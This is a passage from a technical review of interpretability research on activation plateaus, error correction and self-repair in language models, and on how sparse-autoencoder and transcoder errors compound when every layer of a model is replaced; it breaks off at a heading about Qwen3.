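Janiak and colleagues then used 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts from English books to compare OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jumps were sharper in larger models and became sharper during training, while the curves for untrained models were nearly straight. Stable regions therefore develop during training. These regions are also large, since a path that crossed a single boundary changed the sign of hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer's MLP. Results were similar in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma.

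### How plateaus sharpen with depth

The effect of each layer is easiest to see in GPT-2 Large, a 36-layer model that Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) studied in *Activation plateaus*. They also moved between the activations of two prompts, but recorded the result after every later layer. The curve was fairly smooth after a few layers, and each further layer flattened the plateaus and sharpened the boundary between them. By varying the starting layer while keeping the number of layers crossed constant, they found that sharpness depended mainly on that number, although early layers sharpened the curve somewhat more than late ones.

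An invented function shows how repetition produces the effect. Let each layer map a position $t$ between prompt A (0) and prompt B (1) to $3t^2 - 2t^3$. The slope of this function is 0 at both ends and 1.5 in the middle. Two starting points that are 0.1 apart then develop like this:

| Starting points | Distance after 1 layer | After 2 layers | After 3 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0.1 | 0.028 | 0.002 | 0.00002 |
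| 0.45 and 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.33 |

The same function erases a disturbance near one of the prompts and more than triples it halfway between them. Whether such a network damps or amplifies a disturbance depends on where the activation lies and how far the disturbance moves it.

Shinkle and Heimersheim traced this behavior to the MLP layers. When they held the outputs of all attention layers constant at their average along the path, the plateaus remained almost unchanged. When they did the same with the MLP outputs, the plateaus vanished. The curves also looked almost the same in a version of GPT-2 Large from which other researchers had removed normalization by fine-tuning. So normalization isn't necessary for plateaus, although the MLP layers may have taken over a role that it plays in the original model. Shinkle and Heimersheim also computed the overall size of each MLP layer's Jacobian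 at each step along the path. It peaked where the path crossed the boundary, which fits the finding that the plateaus depend on the MLP layers.

This result is awkward for replacement models, because transcoders replace the MLP layers. A transcoder's training includes few inputs that lie between real activations. Its features also have thresholds, so it could have plateaus too, but training doesn't ensure that they lie in the same places as the MLP's.

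A replacement model's residual stream may also be less protected against disturbances than a real model's. Giglemiani and colleagues built synthetic activations by replacing the SAE features active on a real text with others that are active about equally often. They then pushed both kinds of activation in random directions and recorded when the final activation had moved by 20. The synthetic activations had weaker plateaus than the real ones. The gap narrowed but did not close when they chose new features with angles between them similar to those in the real activation. The SAE's reconstruction error explained little of the gap. The experiment shows that an activation made of genuine features at plausible strengths can be less robust than one the model produced. It doesn't show that replacement models lose their plateaus, because the synthetic activations belong to no actual text, whereas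 a decent dictionary's output stays close to a real activation.

### Why a crowded network would need error correction

Heimersheim and Mendel looked for plateaus because a theory predicted them. Under superposition, a model has more features than its stream has dimensions, so the feature directions can't all be orthogonal. Each active feature therefore adds a little to the readout of many others. Suppose 50 features of strength 1 are active in a stream 4,096 wide, and all feature directions are random. Reading off an inactive feature then gives a typical value of $\sqrt{50/4096} \approx 0.11$ instead of 0. An error of this size does no harm in a single layer. But if 32 layers each contributed an independent error this large and none removed it, the total would be about 0.6, more than half the strength of an active feature.

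Hänni and colleagues, in *Mathematical models of computation in superposition* (2024), argue that a network which also computes with such crowded features has to suppress this interference. The simplest way is a threshold. A layer that discards every readout below 0.5 removes nearly all values around 0.11 and keeps the real features. It also removes a disturbance spread over many features, because each readout stays below the threshold, but a disturbance of the same length along a single feature can pass. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026), named this direction-dependent suppression feature-specific error correction.

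Plateaus alone are weak evidence for the theory. A commenter on Heimersheim and Mendel's report pointed out that any model that behaves correctly should have them, with or without superposition, because the correct continuation of a text rarely depends on tiny variations. Heimersheim replied that the results still seemed to require some kind of error correction, though not necessarily the kind the theory describes. A better test has to compare the effects of disturbances in different directions.

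### Pure directions against mixtures

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim asked whether a model reacts more to a disturbance along one feature than to an equally large one along a mixture of two. They took the residual stream $a$ at layer 2, at the last token of a five-token web text, and rotated it by an angle $\alpha$ toward a direction $d$ while keeping its norm:

$$a(\alpha) = \cos(\alpha)\,a + \sin(\alpha)\,\|a\|\,\frac{d_\perp}{\|d_\perp\|}$$

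Here $d_\perp$ is the part of $d$ orthogonal to $a$. They let the model continue from the rotated activation and measured how far the stream at the second-to-last layer had moved, taking the median over 30 texts. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest rotation at which this response passes a threshold. For each pair of directions, they set the threshold at half the maximum response along the less effective of the two. They first tried one threshold for all pairs, but it didn't work because sensitivity differs between directions by a factor of up to about 70 in terms of KL divergence.

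For a mixture with proportions $\cos\varphi$ and $\sin\varphi$ of two directions, the plateau breaks at an angle $\alpha(\varphi)$. They split this rotation into its parts along the two directions and divided each part by the amount that the direction needs on its own:

$$r_1 = \frac{\sin\alpha(\varphi)}{\sin\alpha_1}\,\cos\varphi, \qquad r_2 = \frac{\sin\alpha(\varphi)}{\sin\alpha_2}\,\sin\varphi$$

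Here $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are the plateau-breaking angles for the two pure directions. To the points $(r_1, r_2)$ from many different mixtures they fitted the curve

$$r_1^{\,p} + r_2^{\,p} = 1$$

This is a superellipse, which is a circle for $p = 2$ and approaches a square as $p$ grows. With $p = 2$, the model is as sensitive to mixtures as to the pure directions, apart from any difference in sensitivity between the two pure directions. With a larger $p$, a mixture needs a larger rotation to break the plateau than one would expect from the pure directions. If both pure directions break the plateau at 30°, an equal mixture breaks it at 30° for $p = 2$, at 31.5° for $p = 2.3$ and at 45° as $p$ goes to infinity.

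Nobody knows a language model's true features, so the study used three kinds of candidates. The first kind, contrastive directions, are average differences in activations between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". The study built 33 of these, covering ten natural languages, nine programming languages, and concepts such as gender, wealth and tense, and used the 318 pairs whose directions overlapped little. The second kind came from MELBO, a method that searches for directions that change later activations as much as possible. The third kind were decoder vectors of a sparse autoencoder from Gemma Scope. The controls were random directions, the directions of greatest variance in the activations (principal components, or PCA), and average differences between randomly paired texts. The last control is the strictest because it is calculated like a contrastive direction but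 has no common concept behind it.

These are the exponents for Gemma-2-9B:

| Type of direction | Mean exponent | 95% confidence interval | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 2.30 |
| SAE decoder vectors | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 2.19 |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 2.16 |
| Differences between random texts | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 2.02 |
| PCA | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 1.97 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 2.02 |

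All three kinds of candidates lie above the controls, though the interval for MELBO reaches down almost to 2. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim gradually turned contrastive directions toward random ones, the exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2. The contrastive result held in five other models (Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Yi-1.5-9B). It also held when they disturbed layers 5, 10 or 20, measured at other layers, added the direction instead of rotating toward it, halved or doubled the threshold, or used KL divergence as the response. Across all these variations, the mean exponent stayed between 2.24 and 2.63. Their main model is from the Gemma family, the only one in which Janiak and colleagues had not found the usual stable regions, so that exception may have come from the method or the particular Gemma models.

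### What an exponent above 2 means

The difference between exponents of 2 and 2.3 matters in theory but is small in practice, about one and a half degrees in the example above. With $p = 2$, the response to a disturbance $v$ depends on a quadratic form $v^\top A v$. The matrix $A$ has at most as many non-zero eigenvalues as the stream has dimensions, so it cannot single out more features than that. Even with two features, if one has weight 4 and the other weight 1, an equal mixture has weight 2.5 and provokes a stronger reaction than the weaker feature alone. If both have the same weight, so does every mixture of them. An exponent above 2 removes this restriction.

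The true exponent may be higher than the measured one, because the candidate directions probably match the model's features only roughly. To measure the effect of such a mismatch, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim ran the same test on a toy network with known features. The network removes noise from its inputs and has 4 to 16 times as many features as neurons. The exponent was 3 to 3.4 along the true features, but only 2.3 to 2.6 along directions with a cosine of about 0.8 to them. The lower range is close to the values for contrastive directions in language models. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim put little emphasis on the exact numbers, because the toy network has only two layers, an unusual activation function and random weights with two tuned scale factors.

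They also mention that plateaus might instead reflect a general robustness unrelated to interference, or a mechanism that pulls activations back toward the lower-dimensional surface on which real ones may lie. The preference for candidate features would remain in either case, but it wouldn't necessarily be error correction. An exponent above 2 isn't enough to identify a feature. In preliminary experiments, a search for directions with the highest exponent found some that didn't otherwise behave like features.

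The result suggests that the gain depends on the composition of a disturbance. A dictionary that leaves out a feature, or activates a wrong one, makes an error along a feature direction, and the model should pass on somewhat more of this error than of an equally large one spread over many features. Whether dictionary errors do more harm than random ones has to be tested separately. The evidence also concerns large disturbances. The plateau has already ended at half the maximum response, so the exponent doesn't measure how strongly the model damps small errors within the plateau.

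### Later layers that compensate

A disturbance can fade because later layers barely react to it, or because they react in a way that cancels it. McGrath and colleagues observed the second effect in *The Hydra Effect* (2023). When they switched off an attention layer in a language model, a later layer changed its output and made up for part of the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables units during training and so rewards redundancy. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda removed single attention heads in models of several families and sizes and found that such self-repair is common. On average it restored only part of the head's effect, but the amount varied a lot from prompt to prompt and sometimes overshot.

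One of the mechanisms Rushing and Nanda identified is the final normalization, which doesn't require any layer to respond to a head's removal. If a head contributes a vector of norm 30, orthogonal to the rest of the stream, which has norm 100, the whole stream has norm 104.4. Removing the head lowers the norm to 100, so normalization makes everything else 4.4% larger than before, and any other components that favor the same answer count for more.

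Removing an entire component is a larger disturbance than the small errors introduced by a dictionary or a quantized layer. Chen and colleagues later measured a similar tendency on a finer scale in Qwen3-32B, the cancellation of rounding errors. Compensation makes it difficult to add up separately measured effects, because if a later layer makes up for the loss of a component, the drop in performance understates what that component did in the intact model.

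Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, tested whether the residual stream returns to its usual path after being displaced. They recorded the stream's path through the layers of Llama 3.1 8B, projected it onto the two directions of greatest variance, and laid a grid over this plane. Then they moved the stream to each grid point at a chosen layer and tracked its path from there. After displacements at layers 7, 15 and 23, it came back toward its usual path fairly reliably. They compare this return to the effect of an attractor, a state to which a system returns after a push. After displacements at layer 0, the stream often ended up far from its usual path, and the effect was even more drastic at layer 31, the last layer.

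The evidence for an attractor is weak, though. All the displacements used the same short prompt. Moving the stream to a grid point also replaced the 4,094 coordinates outside the plane with an average, so each test measured the response to both changes. A return within the plane doesn't show that the other coordinates recovered. Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that self-correction is strongest in the lower layers, which is hard to reconcile with the poor recovery at layer 0.

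### Layers that stretch disturbances

Trained layers enlarge some disturbances even at ordinary activations. A common measure of this is the finite-time Lyapunov exponent, which *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) defines through the singular values $s_i(T)$ of the Jacobian across $T$ steps. With layers as steps,

$$\lambda_i = \frac{1}{T}\,\ln s_i(T)$$

A disturbance grows along directions with a positive exponent and shrinks along those with a negative one. For example, an exponent of 0.1 enlarges it by a factor of 3.3 over 12 layers. The residual stream of GPT2-XL itself grows with an exponent of 0.044, so a disturbance there becomes a larger share of the stream only if its exponent is above 0.044.

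Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, measured such exponents in two small Pythia models at different stages of training. Training made each layer stretch disturbances more, but it also made the stretched directions of consecutive layers less aligned, which can offset the extra stretching. For example, if one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse, each has a maximum gain of 2, but together they leave every disturbance unchanged. If both doubled the first coordinate, their combined maximum gain would be 4. In the Pythia models, the exponent for the whole stack of layers settled within the first 3% of training, while the exponents of the single layers kept growing. Multiplying the largest gains of all layers, as the worst-case bounds in the previous section do, therefore overestimates the gain of the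 whole stack by more as training goes on.

Other studies report strong amplification in the later layers. According to *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2025), small disturbances mostly converge in shallow layers and diverge in deeper ones. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026) reports very large gains in later layers for disturbances of size $10^{-10}$, almost regardless of direction, but direction mattered much more at size 0.1. The results for the tiny disturbances probably reflect rounding more than the network's function. In 32-bit arithmetic, neighboring numbers near 1 are about $10^{-7}$ apart, so a disturbance of $10^{-10}$ either disappears or moves a value to the next representable number, which by itself looks like a gain of about 1,000. Dictionary errors are many orders of magnitude larger than $10^{-10}$.

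*Chaos in reason* (2026) finds signatures of deterministic chaos in the internal dynamics of language models. In the strict sense, chaos describes long-run behavior, but, as Farid points out, a forward pass ends after a fixed number of layers, usually between 6 and about 100. Long-run behavior exists only in text generation, where a single changed token alters the input to every later forward pass.

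The stretching that Farid found is compatible with the plateaus, although both become more pronounced during training. A layer can amplify a few directions and still shrink a random disturbance, because a random disturbance has only a small component along any one direction. For example, in a stream of width 512, the width of the smaller Pythia model, a layer might enlarge one direction fivefold and shrink the other 511 to 80%. A random disturbance would come out at about 83% of its original size, but an error along the one sensitive direction would grow fivefold. If the next layers stretch nearly the same direction, that error soon dominates the total. How often this happens in large models depends on the full set of singular values at every layer, and Farid lists measuring them in models above a billion parameters as an open problem.

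## Whether dictionary errors do more harm than random noise

Scores such as variance explained measure the length of a dictionary's error but not its direction, and both affect how much the error changes the model's predictions. Researchers can test how much direction matters by comparing the effect of an SAE's error with that of a random vector of the same length. If the SAE's error changes the predictions more, estimates based on length alone will understate the damage.

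### Gurnee's experiment

In 2024, Wes Gurnee made this comparison in GPT-2 small, using residual-stream SAEs with 32 features per dimension and 2 million tokens of text in sequences of 128. One layer at a time, he replaced each activation $x$ with either the SAE's reconstruction, at distance $\varepsilon$ from $x$, or a random point at the same distance. The reconstruction caused 2.2 to 4.5 times as much KL divergence as the random point, depending on the layer, and raised the loss two to four times as much. The whole distribution across tokens shifted, so the gap didn't come from a few extreme tokens. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) later repeated the comparison with other kinds of noise.

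These SAEs make their reconstructions too short (shrinkage), but the damage comes from the error in direction. When Gurnee kept the original activation's direction and gave it the reconstruction's length, the KL divergence was almost zero. Stretching the reconstruction to the original length made the result slightly worse.

Another possible cause was that the SAE's errors at different token positions reinforce each other, while random errors don't. To check this, Gurnee replaced the activation at a single token. The divergence fell for both kinds of error, but SAE errors still caused more than twice as much as random ones. He also compared individual reconstructions, each with 500 random points. Many did about as much harm as a typical random point and others did far more, so the averages combine ordinary reconstructions with very bad ones.

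The gap was smaller for SAEs on the outputs of attention layers, where the ratio was 0.9 to 1.7. Like transcoders, these SAEs replace one layer's contribution instead of the whole residual stream, so their results may be more relevant to transcoders, though nobody seems to have run the same test on transcoders themselves.

### What random noise should look like

Gurnee called the errors pathological. His argument has four steps:

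1. A faithful reconstruction should leave the next-token probabilities almost unchanged.
2. A random vector of the same length shows how much change to expect from an error of that size.
3. The SAE's error causes 2.2 to 4.5 times as much.
4. SAEs therefore make systematic errors in damaging directions, and training them to make shorter errors may not make them more faithful.

The dispute is about the second step. Gurnee's noise was isotropic, meaning that every direction was equally likely, whereas real activations vary a lot in some directions and very little in others. For a small error $d$, the KL divergence is roughly

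$$D \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, d^\top H\, d$$

where the matrix $H$ describes how sensitive the predictions are to each direction. Isotropic errors of length $\varepsilon$ in a stream of width $n$ cause an average divergence of

$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{tr}(H)}{n}$$

while errors of the same length with covariance matrix $\Sigma$ cause about

$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{tr}(H\Sigma)}{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}$$

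The trace, $\mathrm{tr}$, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first formula averages sensitivity equally over all directions, and the second gives more weight to directions where the errors are large. If the model is most sensitive in the directions where activations vary most, errors that resemble activations do more harm than isotropic ones of the same length.

One possible explanation Gurnee listed is that part of the random noise falls in dimensions that barely affect the model's output. In his example, activations occupy only 500 of 1,000 dimensions, and the other 500 have little effect. Half of an isotropic error's squared length then falls in those other dimensions, so an equally long error confined to the 500 occupied dimensions causes twice the divergence. This would explain a ratio of 4.5 only if 78% of the dimensions had little effect.

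Heimersheim and Mendel found the predicted difference in GPT-2 small, which was much less sensitive to isotropic directions than to directions based on the mean and covariance of real activations. But they had moved each activation toward a randomly generated one, and Lee and Heimersheim pointed out that the direction $x_{\text{target}} - x_{\text{base}}$ also subtracts the original activation. At layer 6, two real activations are on average about 82 apart, so moving 20 units from one toward the other erases about a quarter of the first. Because this erasure is itself harmful, the noise does more harm than a fair baseline would.

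Lee and Heimersheim therefore used a "mixture", their term for the difference between two activations unrelated to the original. Mixtures of real activations had nearly the same effect as mixtures of random ones with the same mean and covariance.

| Type of noise | Direction | Average effect on GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | Any direction, with equal probability | Much weaker than the SAE's error |
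| Mixture | From one unrelated activation to another | Generally close to the SAE's error |
| Difference | From the original activation to another | Stronger than the corresponding mixture |

They confirmed the gap Gurnee found between SAE errors and isotropic noise, but it mostly closed when they used mixtures as the baseline instead. At layer 6, SAE errors closely matched the mixture baseline across SAEs of different sparsity. At other layers the results varied considerably, for unclear reasons. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) write in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that the gap disappears with the mixture baseline, but the layer-by-layer results don't support a claim that strong.

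### What the two comparisons test

An SAE's error does more damage than structureless (isotropic) noise of the same length, and the better baseline doesn't change that. Estimating the damage from a dictionary by adding isotropic noise to the model will therefore give too low a figure. In the mixture comparison, the SAE's errors don't seem worse on average than the ordinary differences between activations, at least in GPT-2 small, so the word "pathological" was probably too strong.

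This is only mildly reassuring. If activations are sums of features, as Lee and Heimersheim assume when they justify their baseline, then the difference between two activations is also a sum of features, some with negative signs. We would expect a dictionary that leaves out real features to produce errors as harmful as such a mixture. An error along a single feature should be slightly worse, because Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that models respond more strongly to contrastive feature directions than to mixtures of them. The similar averages may mean that typical SAE errors are spread over several features. But they could also hide large differences between tokens, and Lee and Heimersheim warn that the mean may be too simple a summary.

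One explanation of Gurnee's gap would even count in favor of SAEs, but it doesn't fit all the results. Suppose a dictionary has found the right feature directions but gets their activations slightly wrong. Its errors then lie along directions the model uses. If later layers suppress disturbances spread over many features, these errors will do more harm than isotropic noise. A dictionary with structureless errors of the same length would look better on Gurnee's test. But this explanation implies that nearly every reconstruction should do more harm than nearly every random point, and Gurnee found many reconstructions that did not.

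Lee and Heimersheim also scaled the SAE's error vectors to different lengths, up to 101. Errors from sparser SAEs changed the predictions more than equally long errors from denser ones. Sparser SAEs usually make longer errors too, so comparing SAEs by variance explained can understate how much fidelity a researcher gives up for sparsity.

### Newer SAEs and larger models

No one seems to have repeated Gurnee's comparison on a much larger model, so the ratio of 2.2 to 4.5 still comes only from one small model and an older type of SAE. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) reports that ReLU SAEs generally reconstruct significantly worse than TopK SAEs, which keep only the $k$ largest feature activations.

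*ScopeSAE* (2026) reports both the normalized squared error and the KL divergence for five designs with $k = 64$, which allows an indirect check. The last column of the table shows the KL divergence divided by the error, scaled so that TopK is 1. The KL values are too large to be ordinary per-token averages, so only their ratios are informative.

| Design | Normalized squared error | KL divergence | KL per unit of error |
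|---|---|---|---|
| RouteSAE | 0.17 | 83 | 0.6 |
| TopK | 0.13 | 109 | 1 |
| ReLU | 0.36 | 651 | 2.2 |
| Gated | 0.36 | 659 | 2.2 |
| ScopeSAE | 0.24 | 495 | 2.5 |

RouteSAE makes a larger error than TopK but changes the predictions less, so the size of the error doesn't determine the harm. Without a random baseline, though, these figures can't show whether any of the errors do more harm than random noise. *ScopeSAE* argues that its high divergence is a side effect of better predictions, because the reconstruction drops what is irrelevant to the next token and moves probability toward the correct one. Even if that is true, a researcher who wants to explain the original model has to count the changed prediction as an error, because the original model didn't make it.

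*Finding features in transformers* (2026) tested larger models, but with SAE features rather than SAE errors. It disturbed Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 1.7B along contrastive directions, SAE features and random directions. The models reacted to much smaller disturbances along the contrastive directions than along SAE features or random directions. This weakens the idea that SAE errors are harmful because they lie along the directions the model uses, at least if the tested SAE features are typical.

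### How much of the error is predictable

Engels and colleagues measured how much of the error can be predicted from the activation, rather than comparing the error with noise. They studied Gemma 2 2B and 9B and Llama 3.1 8B with public JumpReLU and TopK SAEs. They fitted linear regressions to 150,000 of about 247,000 activations and tested the regressions on the rest.

The first regression predicts the squared length of the error from the activation $x$, as $a^\top x$ plus a constant. It explained between 70% and 95% of the variance in most cases, but less in the first few and the last layers. Token identity, the number of active features and the length of the activation were much worse predictors, especially in later layers.

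The second regression predicts the error vector itself. With $B$ for the fitted matrix, it splits the error into two parts:

$$x - \mathrm{SAE}(x) = Bx + n(x)$$

$Bx$ is the linear error and $n(x)$ the nonlinear remainder. The linear part explained 15% to 72% of the error's variance, typically about half. A dictionary that is missing a feature would leave an error linear in $x$ if the model represents that feature's concept along a direction $d$ and a dot product with $x$ can recover the concept's strength.

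Shrinkage, which also produces linear error, can explain only part of the linear error in Gemma. The reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the activations. However, shrinkage alone would make the linear error point almost exactly along $x$, and its cosine with $x$ was only about 0.5. Lee and Heimersheim preferred mixtures as a baseline because an SAE's error need not involve erasing the original activation, but this cosine indicates that in Gemma it partly does.

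Engels and colleagues compared dictionaries of different widths with the same number of active features. Wider dictionaries had less linear error, but the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant in the middle layers. For example, suppose a dictionary leaves 30% of the variance unexplained, half of it linear. If a wider one reduces the linear part to 7% and leaves the nonlinear part at 15%, the total falls to 22%, more than two thirds of it nonlinear. At some other layers the nonlinear error also shrank a little with width, though too few dictionaries were available to be sure. Allowing more active features reduced the nonlinear error more reliably but made the representation less sparse. Extrapolating these trends, Engels and colleagues expect some linear error to remain even in very wide dictionaries.

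Engels and colleagues also trained separate new SAEs on the linear and nonlinear parts of the error from a layer-20 dictionary for Gemma 2 9B, where the two parts were about equally large. The SAE for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, against 54% for the linear part, and its features scored about 5 percentage points lower on an automated interpretability test. These differences are modest but consistent with the idea that the nonlinear part contains fewer features that a larger dictionary could still learn. Using a more powerful encoder, which searched for better activations while the dictionary's features stayed fixed, reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged.

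Both parts of the error hurt the model's predictions. When Engels and colleagues added either part back to the reconstruction, the loss fell roughly in proportion to that part's size, perhaps slightly more for the linear part. Adding $Bx$ to a dictionary's reconstruction would therefore improve the model's predictions, but $Bx$ is a dense vector that is no easier to interpret than the activation itself.

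A dictionary can also score well while missing many features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained four types of SAE on artificial data built from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7 to 9%. The features the SAEs recovered were almost all among the most frequent. Features may be easier or harder to recover from real activations, but a dictionary like this would repeat the same error whenever a rare feature appeared.

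### Whether errors at different layers line up

For a stack of dictionaries, a small correlation between errors is enough to matter. Suppose that $L$ layers each contribute an error of norm 1, that later layers pass it on unchanged, and that any two errors have an average cosine of $c$. The total error then has a norm of about

$$\sqrt{L + L(L-1)\,c}$$

For the 17 layers of the earlier example, the total is 4.1 without correlation, 6.6 for $c = 0.1$ and 9.9 for $c = 0.3$. With 34 layers, a cosine of 0.1 roughly doubles the total, from 5.8 to 12.1.

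No published study seems to have measured these cosines for dictionaries at successive layers. The closest evidence concerns the size of the errors or the harm they do. Gurnee looked for predictors of how much worse than noise a reconstruction is, and the strongest correlation he found was with the same gap at other layers. Some tokens in context are evidently hard for the SAEs to reconstruct at several layers. Engels and colleagues compared dictionaries of different widths at one layer and found that multiplying the smaller dictionary's squared error by a constant predicted the larger one's quite well, so larger dictionaries mostly have high error in the same contexts as smaller ones.

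Errors that are large on the same tokens at every layer matter even if their directions are unrelated. Suppose the error at each of 17 layers has norm 3 on a tenth of the tokens and norm 1/3 on the rest, for a mean squared norm of 1. If a different tenth has the large errors at each layer, most tokens have a total error of roughly 4. If it is always the same tenth, the total is about 12.4 on those tokens and 1.4 on all others. The mean squared error is the same in both cases, but the second concentrates it on a few tokens, where it is more likely to push the activation off its plateau. A good average score for a stack of dictionaries is therefore weak evidence of how accurate they are on a particular hard prompt.

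Engels and colleagues came closer to measuring direction when they tried to predict the SAE error at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B from other SAEs' reconstructions. The reconstructions of the previous layer's residual stream and of the attention and MLP outputs added to it each explained 6% to 10% of the total error, which shows some dependence between layers. But they used the reconstructions rather than the errors as predictors, so the result doesn't show whether errors at different layers point in the same direction. Chen and colleagues found near-orthogonal local errors in a quantized model, but this doesn't answer the question for SAEs either, because rounding has no tendency to leave out the same feature at every layer.

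The cosines would be simple to compute after running the original model once and recording every dictionary's error on the same tokens. Interpreting them is harder because the effect of aligned errors depends on the type of dictionary. Suppose SAEs on the residual stream at layers 5 and 6 both lack a feature that is present with strength 3. On clean input, each makes an error of 3, and the two errors are perfectly aligned. When both SAEs are in place, the first removes the feature and the second has nothing left to remove, so the total error stays at 3 unless the layer between them writes the feature again. Shrinkage, however, compounds. If each of ten successive SAEs shortens its input by 10%, 35% of what the stream contained before the first SAE remains, and newer contributions gain weight relative to older ones.

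Transcoders don't have this overlap, because each replaces a separate contribution to the stream. If five MLP layers each write 2 units of a feature and none of their transcoders includes it, the stream ends up 10 units short.

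## Measurements of models with every layer replaced

If dictionaries at different layers omit the same features, or if one dictionary's errors make another less accurate, the output should get worse when they all run together. A full test replaces every MLP layer without adding error terms, computes attention and normalization from the resulting residual stream, and compares the output with the original model's. Few papers publish such a test. Several others report similar-looking figures from models that still contain part of the original computation.

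### The 18-layer model

The best-known result is from Ameisen and colleagues, who trained cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) of different sizes for a small research model with 18 layers. The largest CLT had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5%, averaged over the layers. They replaced all 17 MLP layers with the largest CLT, left attention and normalization running as usual, and added no error terms. The replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's in about half of the test cases.

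The 11.5% error is presumably a squared error, like the training loss. If so, the typical error vector is about a third as long (√0.115 ≈ 0.34) as the MLP output's deviation from its average. The figure also applies only to clean input, and the dictionaries may do worse in the full run.

A small loss at each layer would be enough to explain the result. A dictionary that left the top token unchanged in 96% of cases would look excellent when tested alone, but if 17 layers were replaced this way and their errors were independent, the top token would stay unchanged in 50% of cases. Errors in real layers aren't independent, because some tokens are hard for many dictionaries at once and a later error can restore the original top token.

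The choice of test cases also affects the figure. Ameisen and colleagues took short passages from the Pile, a public text collection, excluding its books. They kept only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, such as "coupled" after "the optical fiber 104 is optically" in a patent text. Because the original model is right on every one of these tokens, 50% agreement means the replacement model gets half of them wrong.

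On ordinary text the agreement could be different. Suppose that the original model is more than 80% confident on 40% of all tokens, and that the replacement model agrees with it on 95% of these and on half of the rest. The overall agreement would then be 68% with the same dictionaries. Leaving out the tokens that the original model gets wrong probably raises the measured agreement instead, because its top choice on those tokens is usually only narrowly ahead of the alternatives, so a small error can change it more easily. A figure from unfiltered text therefore can't be compared with the 50%, even if it comes from the same kind of replacement model.

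The largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger commercial model from Anthropic, had 30 million features, with 235 active per token. Its normalized error was 21.7%, so the error vector was nearly half as long as the deviation the CLT should reproduce. The 50% agreement applies only to the 18-layer model. Haiku's error is almost twice as large, which suggests lower agreement, but larger models also seem to have sharper plateaus, and nobody knows how much of the resulting robustness remains once the MLP layers are replaced.

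### Cross-layer and per-layer transcoders

In the 18-layer model, agreement with the original rose with the number of features, and CLTs agreed with it more often than per-layer transcoders with the same total number of features. But the CLT is larger at the same number of features because it has more decoders. A CLT for 17 layers has 153 decoders, while 17 per-layer transcoders have 17. With equal training compute, Ameisen and colleagues found that CLTs did better than per-layer transcoders on some measures and about equally well on others.

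A CLT may have an advantage when every layer is replaced because it needs fewer sequential steps. In the 18-layer model, features at layer 1, the first MLP layer, read a residual stream that no dictionary has altered, so what they write to layer 15 is free of the errors made in between. A per-layer transcoder at layer 15 reads a stream that already contains the errors of 14 other transcoders. The more of a later layer's output a CLT can produce from early features, the less that output depends on inputs that contain errors.

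The same shortcut can also cause errors. If a layer-1 feature fails to activate, its contribution is missing from every layer it should have written to, and later encoders may not make up for it. In the 18-layer model, the advantage evidently outweighed this risk. Part of the higher agreement may come from the replacement model taking different steps from the original, as in the Copenhagen example.

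### An image model

A second test without error terms comes from image generation. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, trained transcoders for FLUX.1 schnell, a transformer that turns random noise into an image in four steps, guided by a text prompt. Its first 19 blocks keep image and text in separate streams with separate MLPs, and the next 38 process them together. Mazur and colleagues replaced both MLPs in each of the first 16 blocks with transcoders, 32 MLPs in total, and left everything else unchanged, including attention and normalization.

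The original and replacement models each produce a final latent, a compressed representation that a decoder turns into an image. Over 512 prompts, the two models' latents had a mean cosine similarity of 0.78 and a mean squared error of 0.48. If two latents have the same length, a cosine of 0.78 means that the difference between them is about two thirds as long as either one. The images look more alike than one would expect from these figures. In the ten examples shown, the replacement model kept the composition, object placement and style, and differed mostly in textures, small objects and sharp edges.

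The normalized squared error of individual transcoders ranged from 0.001 to 0.011 in the text stream and from 0.04 to 0.30 in the image stream, so an average over all 32 would obscure the worst errors. According to Mazur and colleagues, the streams differ because the text stream mostly carries the prompt's features along, while the image stream does most of the combining of text and image.

This test is harder than the one on the 18-layer language model in that each of its four steps starts from the result of the previous one, so errors pass through 64 altered blocks. The language-model test is a single forward pass. But this test also replaces fewer than half of the model's MLPs, and the 41 blocks after the replaced ones keep their original weights and may damp the errors, which makes it easier.

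Mazur and colleagues conclude that the transcoders are faithful enough for circuit analysis. That is plausible for questions about whether and where an object appears, but the latent similarity alone doesn't establish it. The 0.78 figure is hard to judge because they give no baseline, such as the cosine between the latents of two different prompts. Keeping an image's composition is also weak evidence that individual features interact as they do in the original model.

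### Near-perfect agreement in Qwen3

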